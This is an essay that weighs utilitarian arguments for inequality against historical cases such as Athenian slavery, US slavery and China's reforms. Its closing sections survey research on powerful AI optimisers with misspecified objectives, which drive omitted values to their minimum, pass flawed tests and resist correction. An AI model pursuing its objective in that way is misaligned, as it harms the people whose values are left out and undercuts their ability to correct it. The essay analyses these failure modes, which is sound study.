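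Venkatesh also thinks the facts that favour equality are more fundamental than the facts that favour inequality. People everywhere need food more than luxuries, but they do not always need the prospect of getting richer to work. Volunteers wrote Wikipedia, and soldiers die for their countries. He thinks a society that could motivate people in such ways would be better by utilitarian standards than one that relied on unequal rewards. The argument is persuasive about basic needs, but Wikipedia is weak evidence that people would do unpleasant work, such as cleaning sewers, without pay.

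### A hierarchy that raises the total

None of these answers covers the case in which hierarchy makes everyone happier. Suppose a thousand people can live as equals, each with welfare 50, or put a hundred of their number in permanent command of the rest. The commanders' decisions are so good that everyone gains:

| | Society of equals | Society with commanders |
|---|---|---|
| 100 people | 50 | 90, as commanders |
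| 900 people | 50 | 52, as subordinates |
| Total | 50,000 | 55,800 |
| Lowest level | 50 | 52 |

Every person is better off in the society with commanders, so a utilitarian prefers it, as does anyone who uses the square-root rule, Nash welfare or maximin. Giving extra weight to the worse off limited the sacrifices that people at 20 had to make for people at 80, but it offers no protection here.

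Someone with O'Neill's view might reject the hierarchy or accept it. Suppose she adds up welfare and subtracts a fixed amount for each person under another's command. The hierarchy raises total welfare by 5,800 units and puts 900 people under command, so she should reject it if the amount is more than about 6.4 units per person. Venkatesh is right that her theory doesn't guarantee a more egalitarian verdict. He also thinks the utilitarian has an advantage because she can measure the importance of equality by its effects on welfare, whereas O'Neill's follower has to set the amount on some other basis.

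The two theories still differ on what is regrettable. Venkatesh accepts that O'Neill can always regret domination, even when the gains outweigh it, and argues that utilitarians can regret it too. They can wish that the country had industrialised without becoming less equal, because welfare would then have been higher still. This argument works when subordination makes people unhappy. But a third society could have the same welfare levels as in the right-hand column with nobody in command. O'Neill would prefer it to the society with commanders. A hedonist utilitarian would consider the two equally good, so she would have no reason to regret the domination.

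A utilitarian whose objective list includes independence can regret the hierarchy. On her theory, the subordinates' 52 units already reflect their lost independence, and they would have more if they were free and kept everything else. Venkatesh writes that the difference between valuing equal relations in themselves and valuing them for their effects is "real, but it is not important". That is fair for most existing hierarchies, which make people miserable, but it is wrong about contented subordinates unless domination itself counts as a loss of welfare.

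Such a hierarchy would be rare, because most of the benefits of command come from coordination. People work better together when someone sets the timetable and settles disputes, but managers can do this even if workers can question and remove them. A defender of unaccountable command has to show that accountability would reduce welfare, perhaps by slowing urgent decisions or letting badly informed people overrule experts. Rulers have often made such claims when it suited them, which gives utilitarians a good reason to adopt Hare's everyday rule against believing them. Hare justified the rule by the errors and biases of human judgement, so it would not restrain a planner who could reliably tell when such a claim was true.

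## Historical societies cited in favour of inequality

Hare's islands and the society with commanders are invented examples, in which hierarchy can make people happier by stipulation. Defenders of inequality also cite real societies, pointing to the philosophy and temples of Athens, the railways of nineteenth-century Europe, the cotton wealth of the American South and the fall of poverty in modern China.

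### What a historical case has to show

Such a case supports inequality on utilitarian grounds only if all of the following are true:

1. Total welfare was higher than it would have been under an alternative that was feasible at the time.
2. The total includes everybody, slaves and foreigners among them.
3. Inequality caused the gain and did not merely accompany it.
4. Less inequality would not have produced the same gain.

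To support inequality, a historical case must show that welfare rose more than it would have under a more equal policy, not only that life improved as incomes became more unequal. If average welfare rose from 40 to 60 in an unequal country, but a more equal policy would have raised it to 65, the inequality left average welfare five units lower. Since nobody measured welfare in the past, historians have to rely on wages, lifespans, and what people did once they were free to choose. The same four conditions apply to cases cited in favour of equality.

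### Athens and the leisure of the few

Aristotle gave the best-known defence of Greek slavery in *Politics*. He thought some people have enough reason to follow instructions but not enough to direct their own lives, and that for them slavery is "both expedient and right". This is partly a claim about welfare, because he believed such people are better off with a master and share the master's interests. But he admitted that the law also enslaved prisoners of war who were not slaves by nature, and that master and slave then have conflicting interests.

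Aristotle argued that we should judge a city's greatness by counting only the members of the state, leaving out the many slaves and foreigners that cities always contain. He equated happiness with virtuous activity, which takes leisure, so he barred the citizens of the best city from farming and trade in a passage reproduced by Classical Wisdom. Other people would have to grow the food, and their welfare had no bearing on whether the city was happy. A utilitarian can't accept this way of counting, even if she agrees that Athens was magnificent.

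Friedrich Nietzsche called slavery "of the essence of Culture" in *The Greek State*, an essay he wrote in 1871 and left unpublished. He did not claim that slavery was good for slaves. He wrote that the misery of toiling people must increase so that a few "Olympian men" can produce art, and he feared that compassion and the wish to equalise suffering would tear culture down. Most scholars read the essay as a call for aristocratic rule. Jeffrey Church (2024), in *Nietzsche's Early Perfectionism*, argues instead that Nietzsche was attacking liberal culture rather than liberal institutions, and was looking for modern substitutes for ancient slavery and war. On either reading, Nietzsche judged societies by their cultural excellence.

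Philosophers call this standard perfectionism, and it can rank societies very differently than total welfare does. Suppose a thousand people could all live at welfare 50 and produce no great art, or a hundred of them could live at 90 and build the Parthenon while the other nine hundred lived at 20. Total welfare is 50,000 in the first society and 27,000 in the second. A perfectionist may still prefer the second, and learning more about how the nine hundred suffered would not show that this preference was mistaken by perfectionist standards.

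The English art critic Clive Bell made a similar argument in *Civilization* (1928). According to H. L. Mencken's review, which the KRAB Archive reproduces, Bell took his examples from Athens under Pericles, Renaissance Florence and Paris before the Revolution. Ann Banfield, in *Art as a Place (or Time) for the Delight in What There Is*, quotes his view that civilisation requires a leisured class and therefore "the existence of slaves". Bell took his values from the philosopher G. E. Moore, who thought friendship and the enjoyment of beauty were the greatest goods and rejected the utilitarian view that pleasure is the only good.

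Bell's view is closer to utilitarianism than Nietzsche's, because people have to enjoy beauty for it to have this value. Banfield describes how the young John Maynard Keynes revised Moore's theory to say that only states of mind are good, and that the goodness of the world is the sum of the goodness in each person's mind. A utilitarian with an objective-list theory of welfare could agree. If a connoisseur's life is worth 1,000 and supporting him takes nine servants whose lives are worth 20 each, the total is 1,180, compared with 500 if all ten lives were worth 50. But the unequal total is higher only because the connoisseur's life is assigned such a high value. And if enjoying beauty adds so much to a life, giving the servants a few free evenings to enjoy it would also add a great deal.

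Bell's contemporaries noticed that he said little about the servants. The Spectator's *What is Civilization?* (1928) complained that he offered most people only some delight in their time off, and no help with the work that fills the rest of their lives. Virginia Woolf joked that his civilisation turned out to be a lunch party at his house. In her novel *To the Lighthouse*, Mr. Ramsay wonders whether the lot of the average person is the right measure of civilisation, or whether the greatest good requires a slave class. He dislikes the second idea so much that he decides to disparage Shakespeare to defend the man who works the lift in the Underground, assuming that he has to choose between them. Keynes later hoped for an economy that would give wage earners the leisure to enjoy the arts.

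In *Human Society in Ethics and Politics*, the philosopher Bertrand Russell (1954) separated the claim that civilisation needs slavery from the claim that slaves do not count. A utilitarian can consider only the first, which Russell thought had some truth. Egyptian and Babylonian priests had the leisure to develop writing and astronomy because of slave labour, at a time when one man's work produced little more than his family needed.

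The most promising utilitarian defence of Athens counts everyone who has benefited from it since. Suppose the city held 80,000 slaves at any one time (historians' estimates vary widely) and slavery cost each of them 10 units of welfare a year for 150 years, a total loss of 120 million units. If a billion later people have each gained an eighth of a unit from Greek mathematics, philosophy and drama, the total gain is 125 million units, slightly more than the loss. A utilitarian has to take this argument seriously, because future people count as much as past ones.

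The argument lacks evidence that slavery produced the achievements. Sparta lived off the forced labour of its helots and left behind little art or philosophy. In Athens, the leisured class did not make most of the art. Nietzsche repeats Plutarch's remark that no well-born youth who saw the great statue of Zeus would want to be Phidias, its sculptor, because the Greeks looked down on artists as labourers. The surviving accounts for the Erechtheion, a temple on the Acropolis, list citizens, resident foreigners and slaves doing the same jobs at the same daily rate. Athens also stood out among slave societies for the equality of its citizens. Poor men voted, and the city paid them to serve on juries. There is at least as much evidence that this equality caused the city's achievements as there is that slavery did.

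Supporting scholars does not require slavery either. If each worker produces 10% more than he needs, a tax on ten workers can feed a full-time astronomer. Russell's *In Praise of Idleness* argues that early peasants would not have parted with their surplus willingly, and that warriors and priests at first took it by force. That might excuse compulsory taxes, but a tax collector needs much less power over people than a slaveholder has. Aristotle himself remarked that masters would not need slaves if shuttles could weave by themselves. Russell thought machines had made it possible for everyone to have some leisure, so even if ancient astronomy depended on slavery, a modern society could not justify slavery on the same grounds.

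### The savings of the rich before 1914

Keynes described a more plausible case in *The Economic Consequences of the Peace* (1919). Before the First World War, he wrote, European society was organised so that much of its growing income went to the rich, the class least likely to spend it, and their savings built the world's railways. Keynes called this arrangement a "double bluff". Workers accepted a small share of what they helped to produce, and capitalists could take the rest on the understanding that they would consume very little of it. Keynes thought there was too little to go round for sharing it out to have made anyone much better off, whereas saving it allowed output to grow for later generations.

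Unlike Nietzsche's argument, this one is about people's welfare, including that of future people. Suppose equal sharing would have raised workers' consumption by 10% immediately but cut growth from 2% a year to 1%. Workers would have been better off for about ten years, but after 50 years they would have had a third less than under the unequal system. A utilitarian would accept workers' lower consumption in the early years if those were the only options.

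The example assumes that wages grow as fast as the economy, and for a long time they did not. The economic historian Robert Allen found that output per worker in Britain rose by 37% between 1800 and 1840, while real wages stagnated and the rate of profit doubled. He called this "Engels' pause", after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of Manchester's workers in the 1840s. Someone who started work at 15 in 1800 would have been 55 when the pause ended. Historians dispute its length, partly because they measure the cost of living differently. Gregory Clark's figures show wages rising earlier.

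Allen's explanation supports Keynes more than his wage figures do. New machinery made capital more valuable while it was still scarce, so profits rose. Owners reinvested much of their profits, and from about the middle of the century there was enough capital for wages to rise along with output. On this account, unequal incomes helped to finance growth that workers' grandchildren enjoyed. The population of England and Wales more than tripled during the century, so there were also far more grandchildren to enjoy it.

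This doesn't show that Britain needed all its inequality. Investment required saving, but in principle a government could have taxed the rich and invested the money, or workers could have owned some of the shares. The rich also spent a lot on country houses and servants, which did nothing for growth. Better drains in the factory towns would have saved many lives while using only a small part of the nation's capital. Equitable Growth's *Today's Economic History* interprets Keynes as saying that inequality was useful in combination with Victorian prudence. The prudence is essential, because a rich class that spends its income gives later generations very little.

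Keynes thought the system he was describing was breaking down. He argued that it rested on psychological conditions that might be impossible to recreate, because people with few comforts do not naturally save on such a scale, and the war had shown everyone that consumption was possible. In *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936), he also called the existing distribution of wealth and incomes "arbitrary and inequitable". He argued that when an economy has too little spending to employ everyone, saving by the rich is more likely to hold growth back than to help it. He still thought incentives justified some inequality, but much less than he saw around him. Marc Morgan (2025), in *Keynes's Vision of Inequality*, finds a concern with distribution throughout Keynes's work, contrary to the common view that he ignored it.

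### American slavery and its hidden costs

In March 1858 James Henry Hammond, a planter and senator from South Carolina, told the US Senate that every society needs a class to do its menial work. He compared this class to a mudsill, the lowest timber of a building, which rests on the ground. Without it, he said, there could be no other class to lead "progress, civilization, and refinement". He claimed that the North had slaves too, whom it hired by the day and paid badly, while the South looked after its slaves for life and kept them content. Hammond therefore claimed to take the slaves' welfare into account, but he relied on their owners' opinion of it.

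Many economic historians accept that plantation slavery was profitable and that slaves produced more per head than free farmers. Richard Hornbeck and Logan (2025), in *One Giant Leap*, accept this as well. Their objection is that earlier accounts of slavery's efficiency left out most of what it cost the slaves. Using their lowest estimate of that cost, the yearly figures per person in 1860, children included, are:

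| Dollars per person | Enslaved | Free |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the work produced | 60 | 40 |
| Amount the worker's household consumed | 30 | 40 |
| Amount the owner kept | 30 | 0 |
| Cost to the worker of living and working this way | 100 | 40 |
| Value produced minus cost to the worker | −40 | 0 |

Emancipation reduced output by $20 a person, but it produced a net gain of $40 a person after subtracting the cost to workers. Hornbeck and Logan set a free worker's cost equal to her wage, because she can turn down a job that isn't worth it to her. A slave could not refuse, so her owner could make her do work that cost her more than the value of what she produced.

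The figure of $100 is based on the pay landowners offered after the Civil War. Under slavery, overseers had driven field hands in gangs at an exhausting pace. Landowners who wanted to keep the gangs had to offer about two and a half times the usual pay, and most freed people still refused. With four million people enslaved, a gain of $40 each comes to $160 million a year, or 3.8% of US output in 1860. This estimate leaves out the whippings, the sale of family members and the loss of control over the rest of life. Adding a payment for the hours outside work raises the cost to $180 and the gain to about 11% of output.

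Hornbeck and Logan base their main estimate on the value people place on their own lives, which economists infer from the extra pay people demand for slightly riskier jobs. This value is typically 100 to 200 times annual income. At 150 times a free farmer's annual income of $40, a life is worth $6,000, or $420 a year at 7% interest. Subtracting the $60 that each enslaved person produced a year leaves an annual gain from emancipation of $360 per person and $1.44 billion in total, about 35% of national output. Brad DeLong (2023), in *What Does Hornbeck & Logan's $1.44 Billion "Aggregate Economic Gain" from Emancipation Really Mean?*, points out that this is about a year's output of the slave states, and that the freed people gained even more, because the figure subtracts what slaveholders lost.

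The $420 estimate is based on the assumption that being enslaved was about as bad as losing one's life. Some former slaves said it was worse, but people's attitudes to small risks of death are an awkward guide to the cost of certain enslavement. The conclusion doesn't depend on this estimate, because slavery was wasteful as long as it cost each slave more than the $60 she produced. Freed people's refusal to do gang work suggests that the work alone cost them more than that. By the same reasoning, the cotton gin may have made the country worse off, because it made raw cotton much cheaper to clean and so led planters to use more slaves.

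These sums are in dollars, and Hornbeck and Logan say that they are not totals of welfare. Converting the sums to welfare would strengthen their case, because a dollar matters more to someone living on $30 a year than to a planter. The main estimate also values a slave's life by the low income of a poor southern farmer, which conflicts with giving each person equal weight. If we use the average American income of $130 instead, the gain from emancipation exceeds national output.

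The economists Allen, Chen and Naidu (2025) estimate welfare more directly, with a model of where people lived, what work they did and what they earned. They find that emancipation raised the welfare of the enslaved by roughly 1,200%, lowered that of free workers by 0.7% and eliminated slaveholders' profits. If these percentages are treated as changes in income, and welfare is logarithmic in income, the four million freed people gained about 2.56 units each and some 27 million free people lost 0.007 each. The freed people's total gain was then more than 50 times the free people's total loss. Slaveholders and their families numbered perhaps two million, and each of them would have had to lose more than 99% of their income to cancel the rest of the gain.

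In their model, national output also rises by 9.1%, because freed people leave farming and move north to work in manufacturing and services, whereas Hornbeck and Logan assume that output fell. Most freed people actually stayed in the South for decades, where new laws restricted their movement, so the 9.1% better describes what freedom could eventually bring than what happened in the 1860s. Both studies leave out the deaths of hundreds of thousands of soldiers in the Civil War. Those deaths are a reason to prefer peaceful abolition, as in the British colonies, but they do not mean that slavery itself produced more welfare.

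Hammond was right that someone has to do menial work. After 1865 free people did it for wages, as they already did in the North, so the work did not require slavery.

### China since 1978

In 1978 most Chinese farmers worked on collective land and had little to gain from working harder than their neighbours. Over the next few years the government let families farm their own plots and sell what they grew beyond a quota, and it later allowed private and foreign companies. *Four Decades of Poverty Reduction in China*, a 2022 study by the World Bank and a Chinese government research centre, found that the number of people living on less than $1.90 a day had fallen by close to 800 million. Meanwhile, according to official figures, the Gini coefficient for incomes rose from about 30 in the early 1980s to 49 in 2008 and then settled a few points lower.

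We can estimate how much welfare the rise in inequality cost. If welfare is logarithmic and incomes follow the lopsided bell curve known as a lognormal distribution, average welfare is

ln(average income) − σ²/2,

where σ (sigma) measures how widely incomes spread. A Gini of 30 corresponds to a σ of about 0.54 and a deduction of 0.15. A Gini of 47 corresponds to 0.89 and a deduction of 0.39. The increase in inequality therefore cost about 0.25 units a head, as much as a 22% cut in everyone's income. But average income rose at least tenfold, which added 2.3 units or more. Even with the poor fully counted, total welfare from income rose enormously.

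Some of the inequality had the same cause as the growth, because when farmers keep what they grow, those who grow more earn more. The economist Justin Yifu Lin estimated that the switch to family farming accounted for about half the growth in crop output between 1978 and 1984. Collective farms had paid everyone much the same, so his estimate is good evidence that a poor country can gain a great deal by letting incomes differ.

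China's record is much weaker evidence that the country needed a Gini index of 47. Poverty fell fastest in the early 1980s, when villages had just divided the land among families in fairly equal shares. Martin Ravallion and Shaohua Chen, two World Bank economists, found that provinces where inequality rose faster did not grow faster and made less progress against poverty. They calculated that with the same growth and no increase in rural inequality, the poverty rate in 2001 would have been about 1.5% instead of 8%. Some of China's inequality also came from rules that did not reward effort, such as the registration system that kept rural migrants from using public services in the cities where they worked.

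### Land reform, the post-war decades and the Great Leap Forward

Defenders of equality often cite Taiwan and South Korea. In 1949 Taiwan's government capped farm rents at 37.5% of the main crop; tenants had commonly paid half or more. It then sold public land to farmers and made landlords sell most of what they rented out. South Korea limited farms to three hectares in 1950, and wartime inflation wiped out much of the value of the bonds that landlords received for their land. Both economies then grew very fast for decades with fairly equal incomes.

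Land reform clearly helped tenants, who kept more of each harvest. Its contribution to growth is less certain, because both countries also had American aid, expanding schools and booming exports. Oliver Kim and Jen-Kuan Wang studied the parts of Taiwan's reform separately and found that distributing formerly Japanese public land raised rice yields, but breaking up landlords' estates did not. Still, Taiwan is a useful counterexample to the idea that only a rich minority will save enough. By the 1970s it was saving around 30% of its income, with a Gini of about 30.

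Incomes also became more equal in rich countries around the Second World War. The best-paid tenth of Americans received about 45% of income in the late 1930s and about a third after the war, and their share stayed near that level until the 1970s. Income per head grew by about 2.5% a year in the United States between 1950 and 1973, and by about 4% in western Europe. Growth then slowed, and inequality later increased. Europe was recovering from the war and catching up with American technology, so greater equality may have had little to do with its growth. But the period shows that high taxes on the rich and strong unions can coexist with rapid growth for a generation.

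The Great Leap Forward shows how badly an egalitarian programme can end. In 1958 the Chinese government merged farms into huge communes, abolished private plots and had peasants eat in communal kitchens, where food was at first free. It also sent millions of farmers to build dams and make steel in backyard furnaces. The famine that followed lasted until about 1961. Estimates of the death toll range from around 15 million to 45 million.

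Equal rewards probably contributed to the famine. Lin argued that farmers had worked hard in the earlier cooperatives because they could leave if others shirked, and that effort collapsed when membership became compulsory. But Xin Meng, Nancy Qian and Pierre Yared found that the harvest of 1959 could have fed everybody, and that more people died in regions that grew more food per head. Officials had reported inflated harvests, and the state took grain according to plans it did not adjust when crops failed, feeding the cities first. Peasants within a commune had similar incomes, but they could not refuse an order, leave, or publicly contradict a false report. This extreme inequality of power probably caused more deaths than the equal rations did.

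### Which cases survive, and how far they generalise

Neither Athens nor the American South supports a utilitarian case for inequality. Athens may have greatly benefited later generations, but there is little evidence that slavery produced that benefit. In the South, slavery increased output, but the harm to the slaves was greater than the gain.

Nineteenth-century accumulation and the Chinese reforms partly support the case for inequality. Both happened in poor economies, where capital was scarce or extra effort had earned people almost nothing. In both, a large part of the unequal income went to people who invested it or produced more to get it. The gains eventually reached most workers, although British workers may have waited 40 years. These conditions limit what we can infer about a rich country today, which already pays people for working harder and can draw on savings from all over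 the world. The two cases also give little support to inherited fortunes that the heirs spend, or to incomes from political connections.

Writers on both sides also tend to choose examples that support their view. Those who favour inequality cite Britain and China but usually pass over tsarist Russia or the plantation economies of the Caribbean, where small elites took a large share of income for generations and most people stayed poor. Those who favour equality would rather cite Taiwan than the communes. A few cases chosen because they succeeded can show that growth is possible with a given amount of inequality, but not how often such an arrangement works.

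## What a powerful optimiser does when equality is left out of its objective

The rulers and planters in these historical cases were limited in how far they could pursue a goal, because they depended on other people's work, knew little about how anyone's life was going, and risked revolt if they demanded too much. A powerful optimiser, such as an AI system far more capable than any government, might face none of these limits. Suppose such a system controls a society's resources and aims at the largest total welfare.

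Removing the limits would not always produce more inequality. In Mirrlees's model, the planner had to leave able people better off because they could hide their ability and work less. If machines did all the work, equalising incomes would not cause any loss of effort, and the classical argument would favour equal shares among people of equal capacity. But other limits have protected people. Edgeworth relied on unrest to stop a society from holding its lowest class in misery, and Hare relied on the rarity of societies in which slavery makes people happier.

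A thorough search is likely to find harmful policies even when they are rare. Suppose one policy in a million raises the measured total by treating some group terribly. A government that considers a hundred policies has about a one in 10,000 chance of finding one. An optimiser that compares ten million should find about ten, and will choose one of them if nothing else scores higher.

### What happens to a value the objective omits

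Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, studied objectives that leave out something people care about. In their model, one person relies on a robot to change the world for her. They assume that:

1. She cares about several features of the world and always prefers more of each.
2. Resources are limited, so once the robot reaches the limit it can raise one feature only by lowering another.
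3. The robot's objective covers only some of the features, and its score rises with each of those.
4. The robot keeps raising its score as far as the limit allows.

If the robot settles on a final state, every omitted feature will be at its lowest possible level. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise a feature in its objective, and get a higher score, so it would not yet have settled. The robot would do this even without hostility towards the omitted feature, because it has another use for the resources.

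Their example is a content feed whose designer cares equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The squares of the four levels can add up to at most 100. Suppose no level can fall below zero, the four start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, and the objective includes only the first two. Total value, the sum of the four levels, starts at 16 and could rise to 20 if all four were at 5. But the optimiser keeps raising the first two until they reach about 7.1 and the others are at zero. Total value is then about 14, lower than at the start.

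Driving a feature to its minimum need not be a disaster, because the minimum may be tolerable. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the loss can be arbitrarily large when two conditions hold. First, any sufficiently large change to the world is either impossible or bad overall. Second, some omitted feature has a low enough minimum. The first condition typically holds because of diminishing returns, as each further gain in revenue adds less value and does more damage elsewhere.

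Whether the theorem applies depends on which kind of equality the objective omits. If the features are individual people's welfare levels, the plain sum includes all of them and the theorem does not apply. It does apply to an objective that ignores some people and so abandons equal weight. Suppose 100 people have one unit of income each, and each person's welfare is the square root of their income. If the objective omits ten of them, the optimiser gives their income to the other 90, whose welfare rises from 1 to about 1.05 each. The total welfare of those 90 rises from 90 to 94.9, but the total for all 100 people falls from 100 to 94.9.

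Equal resources and equal welfare do not always compete with total welfare. If Ann and Bob have the same capacity to turn resources into welfare, with diminishing returns, an optimiser that divides a fixed stock between them will give them equal shares without any instruction to do so. But if their capacities differ, it will give up equality for any gain in total welfare, however small.

Equal standing is the clearest example of a feature left out of an objective. An optimiser that maximises only pleasure will put people under others' command whenever this makes them even slightly happier.

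### Wrong exchange rates and stronger search

A designer might respond by adding equality to the objective. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) found in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* that an objective can cover every feature people value and still be catastrophic if it trades them off at the wrong rates. They were partly responding to the philosopher Neth's objection that real objectives may be crude versions of human values without omitting anything. An equality term with too little weight may therefore offer almost no protection.

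In a simpler part of the model, a designer tests how often an agent's values differ from human ones. The example is a railway junction with two switches and four possible settings. People value the settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last causes a crash. The agent agrees about the first three but values the crash at 1. A test that tolerates one error in four would pass this agent, which would then cause the crash. With ten switches there are 1,024 settings, so even a test that tolerates an error rate of only 0.1% could pass an agent that is wrong about one fatal setting. These results show that dangerous objectives can pass such a test, but they don't establish how often that would happen.

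*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues that a sufficiently capable system tends to cause a catastrophe when given almost any fixed objective that judges only outcomes. The argument assumes that a capable system with an objective unrelated to human values would do far more harm than one that acted at random. Under the paper's conditions, the designer would have to supply an impractical amount of information to make the objective safe. But a system with limited capabilities can still produce valuable results. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) found that as a system optimises an imperfect substitute, performance on the true objective often improves and then declines. They also tested a method for stopping the optimisation early.

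Another way to limit optimisation is to use a quantilizer, which chooses at random from, say, the best-scoring 1% of actions instead of always taking the best one. If only one action in a million gets its high score by harming people, the quantilizer will choose such an action about once in 10,000 decisions. This protection disappears if harmful actions make up most of the top 1%.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two other remedies. The robot can hold the omitted features at their current levels, or the person can keep changing its objective to cover what matters most to her at the time. Neither transfers easily to equality. An optimiser that froze the distribution of welfare would preserve any existing inequality. Revising the objective works only if people notice the problem in time and the system lets them correct it. The model also includes only one person, so it offers no way to decide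 whose revision should count when people disagree.

### Mistaking errors for differences between people

Even an objective that gives everyone equal weight can produce extreme inequality through estimation errors. Suppose 1,000 people all get one unit of welfare from each unit of resources, and there are 1,000 units to share. The optimiser has no information showing that they are alike, so it estimates separately how much welfare each person gets from a unit. Its errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10%, so about two thirds of the estimates are within 10% of the truth. The highest of the 1,000 estimates will typically be about 32% too high, or 3.24 standard deviations.

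If welfare rises linearly with resources, the optimiser gives everything to the person with the highest estimated welfare per unit of resources and leaves the other 999 people with nothing. The estimated total welfare is about 1,320, but the true total is 1,000, the same as with equal shares.

Diminishing returns prevent most of this. If each person's welfare is their estimated capacity times the square root of their resources, total welfare is highest when each person's share is proportional to the square of their estimated capacity.

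| True welfare from x units | Share of the most overestimated person | Share of the most underestimated person | True total | True total with equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| √x | about 1.74 | about 0.45 | about 995 | 1,000 |

About two thirds of people now get between 0.8 and 1.2 units, and the errors reduce total welfare by only half a percent.

A better statistician would move the estimates towards the average, because extreme estimates are usually wrong. But unless she concludes that everyone is exactly alike, the same person still has the highest estimate, and an optimiser with a linear objective still gives that person everything. Sidgwick would have broken an exact tie in favour of equality, but an optimiser will not do this unless its designer programs it to.

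The optimiser's choice is partly justified if people's true capacities differ. Suppose they also vary with a standard deviation of 10%. The highest estimate will then be about 46% above average, and roughly half of that will be real. Giving everything to the person with that estimate would raise the true total by about 23%. A utilitarian who accepts the straight-line assumption has to count that as an improvement.

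Measurement errors can also lower the total. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish cases where over-optimising a measure is useless from cases where it is harmful. Harm is more likely when huge errors are more common than they would be under a bell curve. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) adds that the relationship between the errors and the true goal matters. For example, if a faulty sensor exaggerates the pleasure of someone who gets half as much from resources as other people do, giving him everything would halve the total.

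### Minds that gain more from resources

The measurement example assumes that people are fundamentally alike. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, consider conscious computer programs that could be very different from people. They define a super-beneficiary, a less insulting name for Nozick's utility monster, as a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into its own welfare. They distinguish it from a super-patient, whose interests count for more because of its higher moral status. A utilitarian who gives everyone equal weight can recognise super-beneficiaries but not super-patients.

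Shulman and Bostrom list nine ways that digital minds might get more welfare from resources than humans do. Such minds could need few resources to run, think thousands of times faster than people, or feel pleasures more intense than any human brain can produce. Designers could also give them preferences that are very easy to satisfy, such as a wish for at least fourteen stars to exist. Some of these advantages count only under particular theories of welfare, but needing fewer resources counts under almost any theory that gives digital minds moral importance. If the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much life.

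Their list also includes rapid copying. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that they confuse one mind outweighing a human with many minds doing so together. The objection is correct, and the difference matters for equality because a million copies with ordinary human welfare do not create the extreme gap between individuals that one super-beneficiary would. Copying also avoids diminishing returns, because each new copy starts with nothing and gains a lot from its first few units of resources.

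*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) surveyed 67 experts, whose forecasts suggest that a large number of digital minds is more likely than individual minds with an extraordinary capacity for welfare. The median estimate was a 50% chance of digital minds by 2050. If a machine-learning system becomes the first such mind by 2040, the median forecast was that digital minds would together have as much capacity for welfare as a billion people within five years. Most experts doubted that minds with more than 1,000 times a human's capacity for welfare would contribute much to total welfare within ten years. Caviola and Saad warn that they probably surveyed too many people who take digital minds seriously.

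Shulman and Bostrom say that if super-beneficiaries existed, simple utilitarianism would require people to transfer all resources to them and let humanity perish once humans were no longer useful. Familiar forms of equality could also cause trouble. Suppose a country pays each of its ten million citizens a basic income of $20,000, and 90 million digital minds become citizens. If the budget stays the same, everyone gets $2,000, which might be plenty for a digital mind but too little for a human to live on.

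In "Sharing the World with Digital Minds", Shulman and Bostrom propose a compromise in which digital minds get 99.99% of resources and humans get 0.01%. A total utilitarian would consider this 99.99% as good as giving the digital minds everything. Humans might consider it more than 90% as good as keeping everything, because Shulman and Bostrom expect advanced technology to create astronomical wealth. People who are unsure about ethics should find this attractive, but an optimiser that maximises the total would reject it to gain the last 0.01%. Its designers would have to build the human share into its objective or constraints, and make the arrangement last when humans are a small and slow minority.

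### Giving machines a motive to preserve equality

The computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed building equality into machines' motives before these arguments about digital minds appeared. In *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2005) argued that societies have become more equal partly because people have roughly equal intelligence. Much more intelligent machines would end that balance and could put every worker out of a job. But engineers can choose a machine's motives, unlike the competitive motives that humans inherited from evolution. He wanted a political movement to demand that governments regulate machines' motives to protect social equality.

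Hibbard wanted machines to value the long-term life satisfaction of all humans and to help the least happy first, in line with Rawls's principle. He hoped this would prevent a majority from oppressing a minority. Critics had objected that a machine that values expressions of human happiness might manufacture vast numbers of smiling dolls. Hibbard replied that a superintelligent machine would recognise human happiness better than we do. This misses part of the problem, because a machine that can tell dolls from people may still have an objective that rewards making dolls.

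Hibbard also saw a danger that, if the least happy person is incurably miserable, a machine following his proposal could raise the minimum by letting her die. To prevent this, he suggested continuing to count dead people, at the lowest possible level of happiness. Applied literally, this would leave strict maximin unable to rank outcomes after the first death, because the minimum would stay there whatever happened to everyone else. Leximin would avoid this by comparing the next worst-off person whenever the worst-off are tied, and so on. Hibbard also worried that machines might devote everything to people they could not help, and hoped that superintelligence would leave nobody inconsolable.

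Nash welfare can fail in a similar way. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) notes that one person with zero welfare reduces both the Nash score and the minimum to zero. If the optimiser cannot help that person, both rules give the same score to a world where everyone else flourishes and one where everyone else has nothing.

Objectives that penalise inequality can reward levelling down, though the square-root rule never does. *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (2025) includes penalties for dispersion among the options for machine-learning systems. Suppose the score is average welfare minus 1.2 times the standard deviation. A society with half its people at 80 and half at 20 scores 50 − 1.2 × 30 = 14, whereas one where everyone has 20 scores 20. The optimiser will harm the better-off half if that is easier than helping the others, and it doesn't need the votes that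 politicians would have trouble winning for such a policy.

### A benevolent system with power over everyone

Hibbard's machines might make people equally happy without giving them any control over the machines. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that people would then be unfree even if the machines were entirely benevolent, and compares them to the pets of kind owners. He relies on Pettit's idea of freedom as non-domination. A superintelligent system could interfere in anyone's life at will, and nobody could stop it.

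Pettit suggests an "eyeball test" by which free citizens can look one another in the eye without fear or deference. Sparrow thinks people could not have this relationship with a superintelligence. They would try to please it in case its attitude changed, much as pets try to please their owners.

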